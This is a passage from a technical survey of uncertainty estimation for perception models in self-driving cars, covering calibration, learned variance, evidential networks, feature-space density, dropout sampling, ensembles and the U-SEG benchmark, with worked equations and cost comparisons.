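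Newer classifiers may fail slightly differently. Hekler and colleagues tested some that were underconfident on ordinary photographs and needed a temperature below 1, but corruption alone tends to bring these classifiers closer to calibration. A temperature fitted on ordinary images would therefore probably make them overconfident on corrupted ones.

For segmentation, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) compared models from older ResNet-based designs to transformers on robustness, calibration, and detection of misclassified pixels and out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The recent models were significantly more robust, but their uncertainty estimates were not more reliable overall. This is a problem for vehicles because a model can keep more of its accuracy in bad conditions and still produce misleading confidence scores there. The researchers also found that improving calibration can help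 with detecting misclassifications and OOD input, which fits the example of pixels A and B.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) extends temperature scaling to data from several domains. This presumably helps only if some of those domains resemble the conditions the car will meet. For example, an engineer without labelled images of fog has to guess the temperature for fog instead of fitting it.

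### Learned variance

Some outputs are quantities, such as the depth at a pixel or the position of a box edge, and for these there is no softmax to correct. The usual approach is to give the network two outputs per quantity, a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and to train both against the true value $y$ with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

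A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. Write $v$ for the variance and $r$ for the error $y - \mu$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v - r^2}{2v^2}$$

The derivative is negative when $v$ is below $r^2$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $v = r^2$. If a depth estimate is wrong by 2 metres, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51.

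A deployed network has no true values to compare its predictions with, so it can't calculate the squared error at each pixel. At best, it can learn to predict the average squared error over pixels it represents similarly, so the learned variance is in effect a forecast of the squared error.

Researchers usually treat the predicted variance as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal did. But the loss doesn't distinguish errors caused by noise from errors caused by a poor fit. If the network hasn't learned to estimate depth on wet asphalt, it makes large errors there and learns to predict a large variance, even if the depth labels are perfect.

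This can stop the network from learning the difficult parts at all, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed. The gradient that moves the prediction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Once the predicted variance matches the squared error, the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean is roughly $1/(\mu - y)$. A pixel that is wrong by 0.1 metres then has a gradient of size 10, and a pixel that is wrong by 5 metres has one of 0.2. With plain squared error, the gradients would be 0.1 and 5. The Gaussian loss thus gives the most weight to pixels that are already nearly right. As those pixels improve, their predicted variance shrinks and their weight grows further.

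Their demonstration uses a sine curve with almost no noise, which a small network ought to fit easily. The network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates with squared error, but still fit badly after 10 million with the Gaussian loss. Under the Gaussian loss, it first learned roughly a straight line, with a variance that covered the distance to the curve. Then it began to fit the curve from the left, the variance there collapsed, and the rest of the curve no longer had much influence on training. The result could be mistaken for a sensible model of noisy data.

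In a more realistic task, the network predicted how a sliding object would move. It assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and learned almost nothing from it. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important cases, in which the object was physically interacting with something.

The repair, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the prediction becomes

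$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the gradient of plain squared error. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they recommend starting with, both pixels in the example have a gradient of size 1. The factor leaves the minimum for the variance at the squared error.

On the sliding-object task, $\beta = 0.5$ cut the typical error to a third, from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The results were much weaker on the task closest to driving, predicting depth from photographs of rooms in the NYUv2 dataset. The error fell by under 2%, from 0.385 to 0.379, and the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted depth and uncertainty together fit the data, worsened from −4.5 to −7.5. Seitzer and colleagues present the method as a choice about which points the network should fit well, and say that no single loss suits every task. These results are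 a reason for a designer who needs the variance itself to test the original loss too.

In both versions, the network learns its variances only from training images, so the variance it outputs for an unfamiliar object is an extrapolation that could be large or small.

### Evidential networks

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposes replacing a classifier's single list of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution over such lists. This distribution has one positive parameter per class. The ratios between the parameters set the average probabilities, and their total sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

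The network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, called its evidence. The rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the stated uncertainty, which some papers call vacuity.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Top probability | Stated uncertainty |
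|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 89, 19, 9 | 90, 20, 10 | 0.75 | 3/120 = 0.025 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |

The first two cases have identical class probabilities, so a softmax output would be the same for both. The second prediction is interpreted as resting on thirteen times as much evidence as the first (117 against 9). With no evidence, every list of probabilities is equally likely, which Sensoy and colleagues describe as the "I do not know" state.

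They illustrated the benefit by rotating a handwritten digit 1. An ordinary softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty estimate rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

The training loss for one image is the expected squared distance between the true label and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, it works out as

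$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum falls as the probabilities approach the label, and the second falls as the total evidence grows. A further penalty pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, because a strong penalty at the start could drive all the evidence to zero before the network learns anything.

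That danger continues after the first rounds of training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that gradients vanish where the evidence is zero, so the network can't learn from the images it most needs to learn from. In the original design, this happens because the ReLU output turns every negative number into zero. If all the raw scores for an image are negative, a small change in any of them leaves the evidence at zero and the loss unchanged, so training gets no signal about how to adjust the network.

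### What the stated uncertainty measures

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model learns from more suitable data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that the uncertainty of most evidential networks does not do this, and that the training loss is the cause. They show that several losses in common use, though their inventors justified them in different ways, all push the network's Dirichlet parameters towards the same fixed target:

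$$\alpha_k \to 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the true frequency of class $k$ for images of that kind, and $\lambda$ is the weight an engineer gives to the penalty on evidence. The formula does not include the number of training images.

Suppose that for one kind of pixel the true frequencies are 8/9, 1/9 and 0, and that $\lambda = 1/9$. The target parameters are then 9, 2 and 1, as in the first row of the table, which gives an uncertainty of 0.25. A network that has learned these pixels perfectly from unlimited data should still output 0.25. If the engineer changes $\lambda$ to 0.0001, the target uncertainty for the same pixels falls to about 0.0003. Neither number measures how much the network has left to learn, because the engineer's choice of $\lambda$ determines both.

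When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of data, test accuracy rose but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate was no better, since it changed with $\lambda$ even though the images and labels stayed the same. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), published at about the same time, also questions these estimates. According to Shen and colleagues, its argument is that the learned uncertainty does not match a reference distribution.

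The formula fits the 2018 method of Sensoy and colleagues less exactly. That method's squared-error loss leads to a fixed target with no simple expression. Its penalty also exempts evidence for the true class, whereas Shen and colleagues write the penalty as covering all evidence. Their experiments with growing data used four later methods. Even with the exemption, the 2018 method's stated uncertainty can fall without any reduction in ignorance. If the labels for some kind of pixel never vary, more evidence for the right class always lowers the loss, so the stated uncertainty can keep falling simply because training runs longer on the same images.

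Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks often detect unfamiliar images well because the total evidence works as an OOD score. Training drives the total to a high value on familiar images, and it may well be lower on unfamiliar ones. Energy-based OOD detectors use almost the same mechanism but are not claimed to measure epistemic uncertainty. Consistent with this explanation, the evidential detectors on CIFAR-10 improved as the penalty weight $\lambda$ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target total from 20 to about 10,000. The weight varies a lot in practice. Hofman and colleagues used 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, so it is doubtful that the two networks' stated uncertainties can be compared.

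*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to search results, accepts the criticism and treats evidential learning only as a heuristic that can give a useful proxy for uncertainty. It relies on an added entropy term and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to a point. This seems fair for anyone who only needs a ranking, but it gives up the main thing the method promised.

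Another reply, *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), derives the loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations, and proves a bound on how well the model generalises. It also adds a layer that keeps evidence from growing excessively for all classes, and reports better results than earlier evidential methods. However, a variational derivation can't settle the matter alone, because one of the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed already had such a derivation and still led to the fixed target. Showing that the stated uncertainty falls as the training set grows would settle it.

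Shen and colleagues propose a method that passes this test. They train 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, so the method still needs only one pass at run time. The spread depends on the data, so it can shrink as the data grows, and in their tests it did. The method was best or close to best at both OOD detection and failure detection, with the clearest lead on CIFAR-100. All of these tests used small photographs with one label each, and training 100 networks on full-resolution street scenes would take much more computation.

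### Distance and density in feature space

Some methods recognise unfamiliar inputs more directly, by comparing them with the training data. They compare features, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Comparing raw pixels is of little use because moving a camera slightly can change most of them.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Gillis and Trappenberg date to 2023, measures the density of training features around the new one. After training, it takes the features $z$ of all training examples of each class $c$ and computes their mean $m_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how far they spread in each direction. The distance of a new feature from a class is then

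$$d_c(z) = \sqrt{(z - m_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z - m_c)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the class's own spread. Suppose a network has two features, which for cars have a mean of (10, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. An object at (13, 0) is 3 away from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5, because cars vary a lot in that direction. An object at (10, 2) is only 2 away but has a Mahalanobis distance of 4, and the density of cars there is nearly a thousand times lower than at the first object. DDU adds up the densities of all the classes and treats a low total as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by the softmax entropy, so an ambiguous view of a familiar object can have both a high density and a high entropy.

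The Spectral-Normalized Gaussian Process (SNGP) builds the distance into the prediction by replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance $s^2$ grows as features move away from those seen in training. A standard approximation then divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$, which acts as a temperature that varies with the input. At a variance near zero, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94. At a variance of 7.6, the divisor is 2 and the confidence drops to 0.74. SNGP thus addresses the weakness of ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the same divisor in sun and fog, provided that the features of a foggy image lie further from those seen in training.

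An unfamiliar object might get the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. Ordinary training only rewards a network for separating the labelled classes, so the network can discard any detail that doesn't help with that. Suppose a network has learned to separate pedestrians from cars mainly by how tall and narrow they are. An upright fridge in the road could then get the same features as a pedestrian. Its density would be high and its distance low, and no calculation on those features could tell it apart from a pedestrian.

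The remedy is to make the network preserve distances, at least roughly. For a network $f$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the requirement is

$$a\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le b\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

with $a$ above zero. The lower bound stops different inputs from landing on the same features. The upper bound stops a trivial change in the image from moving its features far away, which would cause false alarms.

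Residual networks can meet this condition. Each block outputs $x + g(x)$, its input plus a correction. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the block changes them by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. Spectral normalisation limits the stretching by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a set factor.

But the guarantee is loose. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink to a thousandth or grow 58-fold. Networks for images also reduce millions of pixel values to far fewer features, so they can't keep every pair of images apart. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of how much two images differ in meaning. Spectral normalisation makes collapse less likely, but tests are still needed to show whether the features keep the differences that matter on a road.

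*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) provides evidence for the concern about collapse. It compares OOD detectors, including evidential networks, and concludes that Mahalanobis distances computed at several scales work best. It also concludes that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre, makes detection worse. A network can produce tight clusters by discarding variation that would also have distinguished unknown objects from known ones, so tighter clusters don't necessarily help a method based on distance.

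Density estimation can also fail. Shen and colleagues tested evidential methods that compute their evidence from a learned density over features. The methods had no clear advantage over a simpler evidential network, and density models could do badly even when the features had a moderate number of dimensions. Their networks used only 6 feature dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. DDU's Gaussians can fail in far fewer ways than a learned density model, but they assume that each class forms a single oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour search avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to stored training features.

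Low density alone also can't be used to tell whether the object or the conditions are unfamiliar, since the features of a familiar car in heavy snow may lie as far from the training features as those of a sofa in clear weather.

### What a single pass costs

The methods differ in how much training they need and in what they add to each image.

| Method | Training | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
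| Temperature scaling | One number, fitted on held-out images | One division per logit |
| Learned variance | The network, with a new loss | One more output per quantity |
| Evidential network | The network, with a new loss | Almost none |
| Feature density | Means and covariances after training, usually with spectral normalisation during it | A distance to every class for every feature vector |

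A single-pass method runs the network only once, but the calculation afterwards can be large in segmentation, which may matter in a car with limited computing power. Suppose a network produces 256 features per position at a quarter of the image's width and height, which gives 131,072 positions for a Cityscapes image. With nineteen classes and a separate covariance for each, computing the distances to the class means takes about 160 billion multiplications per image. If all classes share one covariance, the program can transform each feature vector once and reuse the result, which reduces the total to about 9 billion.

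Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, from July 2026, rates methods on the computation they need and the quality of their results. Deep ensembles remain its gold standard, but it also puts DDU and two related distance-based methods, which need much less computation, in the top tier for OOD detection. The ratings are qualitative judgements based on the literature, so they don't replace a test of these methods on the same street scenes. The survey also notes that a closed-form single-pass method offers only its own measure of uncertainty. DDU, for example, returns a density, and it has no ensemble members whose disagreement could be computed as mutual information.

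Temperature scaling and feature density use the same trained network, so an engineer can use both. In line with the results of Jaeger and colleagues, a car could use the recalibrated confidence to judge familiar classes and the density to flag unfamiliar objects, with a separate threshold for each.

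## Estimates from many predictions: dropout sampling, ensembles and augmented images

Sampling methods produce several predictions for the same image. Their average becomes the prediction, and their disagreement is extra evidence that a single pass can't supply. If sample $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{m,k}$ at some pixel, the average over $M$ samples is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

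The entropy of this average is the sum of the mean member entropy and the mutual information. Depending on the method, the samples differ in the network's weights, the image, or when the camera took it.

### Dropout left on after training

Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting. It sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training and scale down the weights to compensate. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The method, MC dropout, runs the image through the network several times, drops a new random set of units each time and averages the outputs. It works on any network already trained with dropout.

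Gal and Ghahramani justify dropout sampling in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its possible weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set. They show that training with dropout approximates such a network, so each random pattern of dropped units counts as a draw from an approximate posterior.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted this reading. Any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, they argued, and engineers often set the dropout rate without using the data at all. A single layer shows what worried them. Suppose a logit is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from separate units, and each unit stays on with probability $q$. The variance of the logit between runs is

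$$q(1-q)\sum_i c_i^2$$

Suppose two logits both equal 4 when every unit is on, one from ten contributions of 0.4 and the other from a single contribution of 4. With $q = 0.9$, the first has a standard deviation of 0.38 and the second has one of 1.2. The spread depends on the chosen dropout rate and on how many units contribute to the logit, and neither has to change when the network is trained on more pedestrians. The data does affect the weights, though, and in Kendall and Gal's street-scene experiment the dropout variance fell as the training set grew.

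### Separately trained networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead trained several complete networks, five by default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different order. The loss is a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood. Each network can also be trained on copies of the images with every pixel value shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

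Older ensembles, such as those built from decision trees, often train each member on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In these experiments, this sampling made the neural networks worse, and random starting weights and shuffling were enough to make them differ.

For a numerical output such as distance, member $m$ predicts a value $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's variance is

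$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the predicted values. If two networks place a car at 20 and 24 metres, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 22 metres with a variance of 5. Most of that comes from the disagreement, which neither network could have reported alone.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and asks how far its weights could move before they fitted the training data noticeably worse. Near the trained weights $w^*$, the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights, is roughly

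$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H (w-w^*)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L}$, so near $w^*$ it is a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$. A single weight with a curvature of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. Four times as much data of the same kind would raise the curvature to about 400 and halve the standard deviation, so the amount of data enters the formula directly.

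For a network with 100 million weights, $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries. Practical versions therefore simplify $H$ or use it only for the last layer, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain. A last layer that turns 256 features into 19 logits has 4,864 weights, and its full $H$ has about 24 million entries. At run time, the program computes the features once, then either repeats the last layer with sampled weights or uses a closed formula.

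The drawback is that every sample starts from the same features. If the network gives an upright fridge the features of a pedestrian, all the sampled last layers will probably label it a pedestrian. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the last-layer Laplace approximation greatly improved calibration but ranked errors no better than the plain network did. Temperature scaling showed the same pattern, and both methods had used validation images to adjust the confidences.

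### Changing the image

Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered copies of the input image. In their large comparison, U-SEG, Smith and Ferrie flip the image horizontally, rescale it to 0.8 and 1.25 times its size, or do both. They then reverse the change in each output so that the pixels line up, and average the outputs. They also tried adding random noise but dropped it because performance fell sharply. They suspect this happened because the networks had not been trained on such noise.

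A car's camera also already records slightly different views of the same scene. To use an earlier frame as a sample, the program estimates how each pixel has moved since then (the optical flow) and shifts the old prediction to match the new image. This fails wherever something was hidden in the earlier frame. Even the flow data supplied with VIPER, a simulated driving dataset, has gaps, for example at pixels that show pedestrians.

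### What each sample costs

| Method | Training | Work per image for $M$ samples | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | One network | $M$ passes through everything after the first dropout layer | One set |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$ full passes | $M$ sets |
| Last-layer Laplace | One network, then the curvature | One pass and $M$ last layers | One set and a covariance matrix |
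| Test-time augmentation | One network | $M$ full passes | One set |
| Earlier frames | One network | One pass if the program keeps old outputs, plus optical flow | One set |

Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that dropout passes can run in parallel and so take no longer than one, provided the hardware has room for all of them at once. Smith and Ferrie activated the dropout layers only in the decoder, so a program could in principle run the feature extractor once and repeat only the rest.

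Storing the outputs can also take a lot of memory. One full-resolution Cityscapes prediction holds about 40 million probabilities, or 160 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so twenty samples would take up 3.2 gigabytes. A program can avoid this by keeping only running averages of each pixel's nineteen probabilities and entropy, which are enough to calculate both parts of the entropy split.

### Sharing computation between members

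Several designs try to get an ensemble's disagreement without running five full networks. Packed-Ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues introduced in 2023, put all the members inside one network by dividing its channels into groups that never mix. A layer that connects $C$ channels to $C$ channels needs $C^2$ weights per filter position. Divided into $M$ groups, it needs only $C^2/M$. Widening the whole layer by a factor $\alpha$ brings this to

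$$\frac{\alpha^2 C^2}{M}$$

With four members and $\alpha = 2$, the layer needs as much computation as the original, and one pass produces four predictions. Each member is half as wide as the original network, so it may well be less accurate alone.

Multi-input networks go further by sharing most layers among the ensemble members. During training, the network receives, for example, three different street images stacked together and must produce a separate output for each, so it learns three partly separate routes from input to output. At run time, the program feeds in three copies of one image and gets three predictions in one pass. Only the first and last layers grow, but the routes must share the limited capacity of the layers in between. Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt presented a version for per-pixel numerical predictions at one of the UNCV workshops.

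BatchEnsemble saves more memory than computation. All members share one weight matrix, and each member multiplies the matrix's rows and columns by its own factors. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a new member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million, but the program still computes every member's output. Masksembles replaces dropout's random patterns with a fixed set, which places it between MC dropout and an ensemble. A shallow ensemble shares one feature extractor among several output layers.

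Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from ensemble members that span the full network and converge to different solutions. But in tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the shallow ensemble detected corrupted images better than any other method that outputs a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles. This result depended on the score used, and with the epistemic term of the entropy split, the shallow ensemble only matched the plain network.

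Engineers can use existing libraries for these methods. Torch-Uncertainty, Lightning-UQ-Box and Untangle (Mucsányi and colleagues) each support one machine-learning framework. Hofman and colleagues' *probly* works with PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax. It adapts an existing model, for example by inserting random layers or duplicating parts of it, then computes and evaluates the uncertainty. A shared library also makes comparisons fairer, since otherwise a new method may beat an old one only because someone implemented the old one badly.

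### Why members have to disagree

Five identical networks cost five times as much as one and add nothing. The Brier score makes the value of disagreement exact. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise,

$$\underbrace{\sum_k (\bar p_k - y_k)^2}_{\text{score of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m,k}(p_{m,k}-y_k)^2}_{\text{average score of the members}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m,k}(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

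Suppose a pixel shows a pedestrian and two ensemble members give that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50. Averaging their predictions gives 0.6, which scores 0.32. The improvement of 0.18 equals their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions summed over both classes. But disagreement helps only if the individual members stay accurate, and those trained on the 63% samples did not.

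Correlated errors also limit what more members can do. If every member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.2, five members leave 36% of the variance. At 0.9 they leave 92%, and a thousand would leave 90%.

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, compared these sources of diversity on lung, throat and eye scans. They combined four ways of modelling ambiguity in the image with deep ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to snapshots of the weights from late in training. Ensembles did best on most tasks. Christensen and colleagues suggest this is because ensemble members come from separate training runs, while dropout and SWAG draw all their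 samples from one run. Still, in every model that sampled weights, the epistemic term averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric term, and multiplying it by a constant didn't help.

Earlier work they cite found that this term shrinks further as networks grow. That is awkward for current driving models, many of which start from one large pre-trained backbone. Ensemble members that start from the same pre-trained weights lose much of the random initialisation that deep ensembles rely on.

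Averaging also affects calibration, because when confident members disagree, their average is less confident than they are. This helps if the network is overconfident but can make calibration worse if it is underconfident.

### Matching the masks

For a network that outputs class probabilities at each pixel, averaging the samples is simple because pixel 500 in one sample corresponds to pixel 500 in the next. Mask2Former outputs a list of candidate objects, whose order can change between samples. The fourth mask in one sample may show the same cyclist as the twenty-first in another, so averaging the two fourth masks could blend the cyclist with a parked van.

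Smith and Ferrie's solution, Mask Distance, pairs each mask with the closest one in the next sample, comparing them pixel by pixel and ignoring class labels. For example, a mask with values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 over four pixels is at distance 0.2 from a mask with values 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and at distance 1.65 from one with values 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.9, so the program picks the first. From the third sample onwards, the program compares each new mask with the running average of those already matched, which keeps memory use constant and lets twenty samples fit on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

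They compared this with an older matching method, which was slower and needed memory for every sample, and with averaging the features inside the decoder, which needs no matching. Averaging the features was by far the fastest but gave poor segmentations and uncertainty estimates. A car that needs only the class of each pixel could also avoid matching by converting each sample to per-pixel class probabilities before averaging.

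### U-SEG: where sampling beat a single network

U-SEG covers two driving datasets, Cityscapes and VIPER, and also tests models trained on one with images from the other. It uses three backbones (ResNet50, Swin-B and DINOv2) with the same Mask2Former decoder. The 39 configurations are one plain network and 38 combinations of up to ten dropout samples, up to five earlier frames, flips and rescaling. For example, three dropout samples combined with a flip give six predictions. Smith and Ferrie repeated everything with three random seeds and computed up to 11 uncertainty measures for each configuration. They didn't test deep ensembles, the strongest method in most other comparisons.

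They report the results mainly as percentage changes from the plain network, which ranged from losses of around 100% to gains of around 75%.

| Use | Semantic segmentation | Panoptic segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Sampling helped, and combinations could help most | Mixed, with some very poor results on VIPER |
| Failure detection | One method, such as augmentation, was usually enough | The plain network was best |

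The test of the third use, OOD detection, compared images with and without an inserted object, and sampling often improved on the plain network by more than 10%. Using earlier frames as samples worked exceptionally well, but Smith and Ferrie attribute this partly to the set-up. The object was pasted into the current frame but not the earlier ones, so old and new predictions were bound to disagree there. A real object on the road, such as a sofa, would usually appear in several frames as the car approached. Adding more frames made the result worse, presumably because more of the samples then showed an empty road.

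More frames also hurt failure detection, especially in panoptic segmentation, where small alignment errors at object edges can turn a correct object prediction into a wrong one. These extra errors worsen the method's AURC.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of sampling. The results for failure and OOD detection use each configuration's best measure, which gave the sampled configurations more chances to score well by luck, since a plain network can produce only six of the 11 measures. For calibration, the plain network had not been recalibrated because there were no held-out images to do it with. Temperature scaling might have closed much of the calibration gap with almost no extra computation.

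No measure was best on every task. Mutual information was clearly best for OOD detection, and the entropy of the average prediction was best for panoptic failure detection. The OOD result fits the theory that disagreement between predictions, which mutual information measures, is the better sign of an unknown object.

DINOv2 is the surprise in these results, because models built on it had done very well in the BRAVO challenge. In U-SEG they had no consistent lead and tended to trail at OOD detection. One reason is that they often segmented no better than the much older ResNet50:

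| Dataset | DINOv2: mIoU | ResNet50: mIoU | DINOv2: panoptic quality | ResNet50: panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 75.2 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| VIPER | 73.8 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| ADE20K (smaller DINOv2) | 50.1 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 |

Smith and Ferrie tried longer training, other starting weights and freezing most of the backbone, but none of these helped. They blame the lack of variety in the two driving datasets, since DINOv2 did clearly better on ADE20K, which has more varied scenes. The models' unequal starting points could also explain part of the result. On Cityscapes, the DINOv2 decoder started from random weights, while Mask2Former's developers had already trained the ResNet50 model. On VIPER, the DINOv2 decoder started from weights trained on another dataset, and the DINOv2 model had the higher mIoU. These results are therefore weak evidence against foundation-model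 backbones.

### Whether the two estimates can be separated

If the aleatoric and epistemic terms measure different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. The two terms had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

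Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators and estimated that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. They calculated this limit for a different decomposition, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large.

A short calculation suggests where much of the rest comes from. For a yes-or-no question, suppose sampling shakes the logit by a small standard deviation $s$ around a prediction $p$. The mutual information is then roughly

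$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,p(1-p)$$

This term is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the entropy is also largest. With $s = 0.5$, it is 0.031 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0012 at 0.99. If a method perturbs every logit by about the same amount, the two terms rank all images identically, even though one is called "epistemic". The rankings can differ only if the members disagree much more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

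Mucsányi and colleagues got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing the plain network's own uncertainty with an unrelated method, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space. The distance was unrelated to annotators' disagreement but was the best method for detecting corrupted images. However, it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, following its developers' procedure, and it was no longer the best at the next severity level. DDU, which also measures density in feature space, was the worst of all the methods at detecting corrupted images, with an AUROC of 0.675.

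A low correlation also proves little on its own, since a random number would have a correlation of zero with anything. This weakens the evidence from *HybridFlow* (2025), which reports that its two estimates had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation of three methods on numerical prediction tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model. The correlation fell when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to tell the two sources apart. But removing the top of the range tends to lower a correlation anyway, so the drop would probably have appeared without such learning.

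Christensen and colleagues tested how useful the two terms were, not how correlated, by asking whether the epistemic term detected shifted scans better than the aleatoric term, and whether the aleatoric term better matched disagreement between doctors. Both were true for most models, most clearly for ensembles. This is more encouraging than the ImageNet result, but the two are compatible, because highly correlated terms can still differ enough for one to be slightly better at its own task. For models other than ensembles, shift detection still depended on how the model handled ambiguity, which it shouldn't if the terms were separate.

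*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) points out that a poorer brain scan is both more ambiguous and less like the training scans, so the ensemble members may disagree for either reason. Fog may make the two causes equally hard to separate in road images.

### When a car should pay for samples

Smith and Ferrie measured running times on a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, and found them roughly proportional to the number of samples. A car's computer will run at a different speed, but the proportion should hold if the passes run one after another. Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second and one pass takes 40 milliseconds. Only two passes fit in the 100 milliseconds between images. At 20 metres per second, a car that waits for the four extra passes of a five-member ensemble travels another 3.2 metres before it can react. The same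 computing power could instead run a larger single network or process the image at a higher resolution, and U-SEG doesn't test whether either would be a better use of it.

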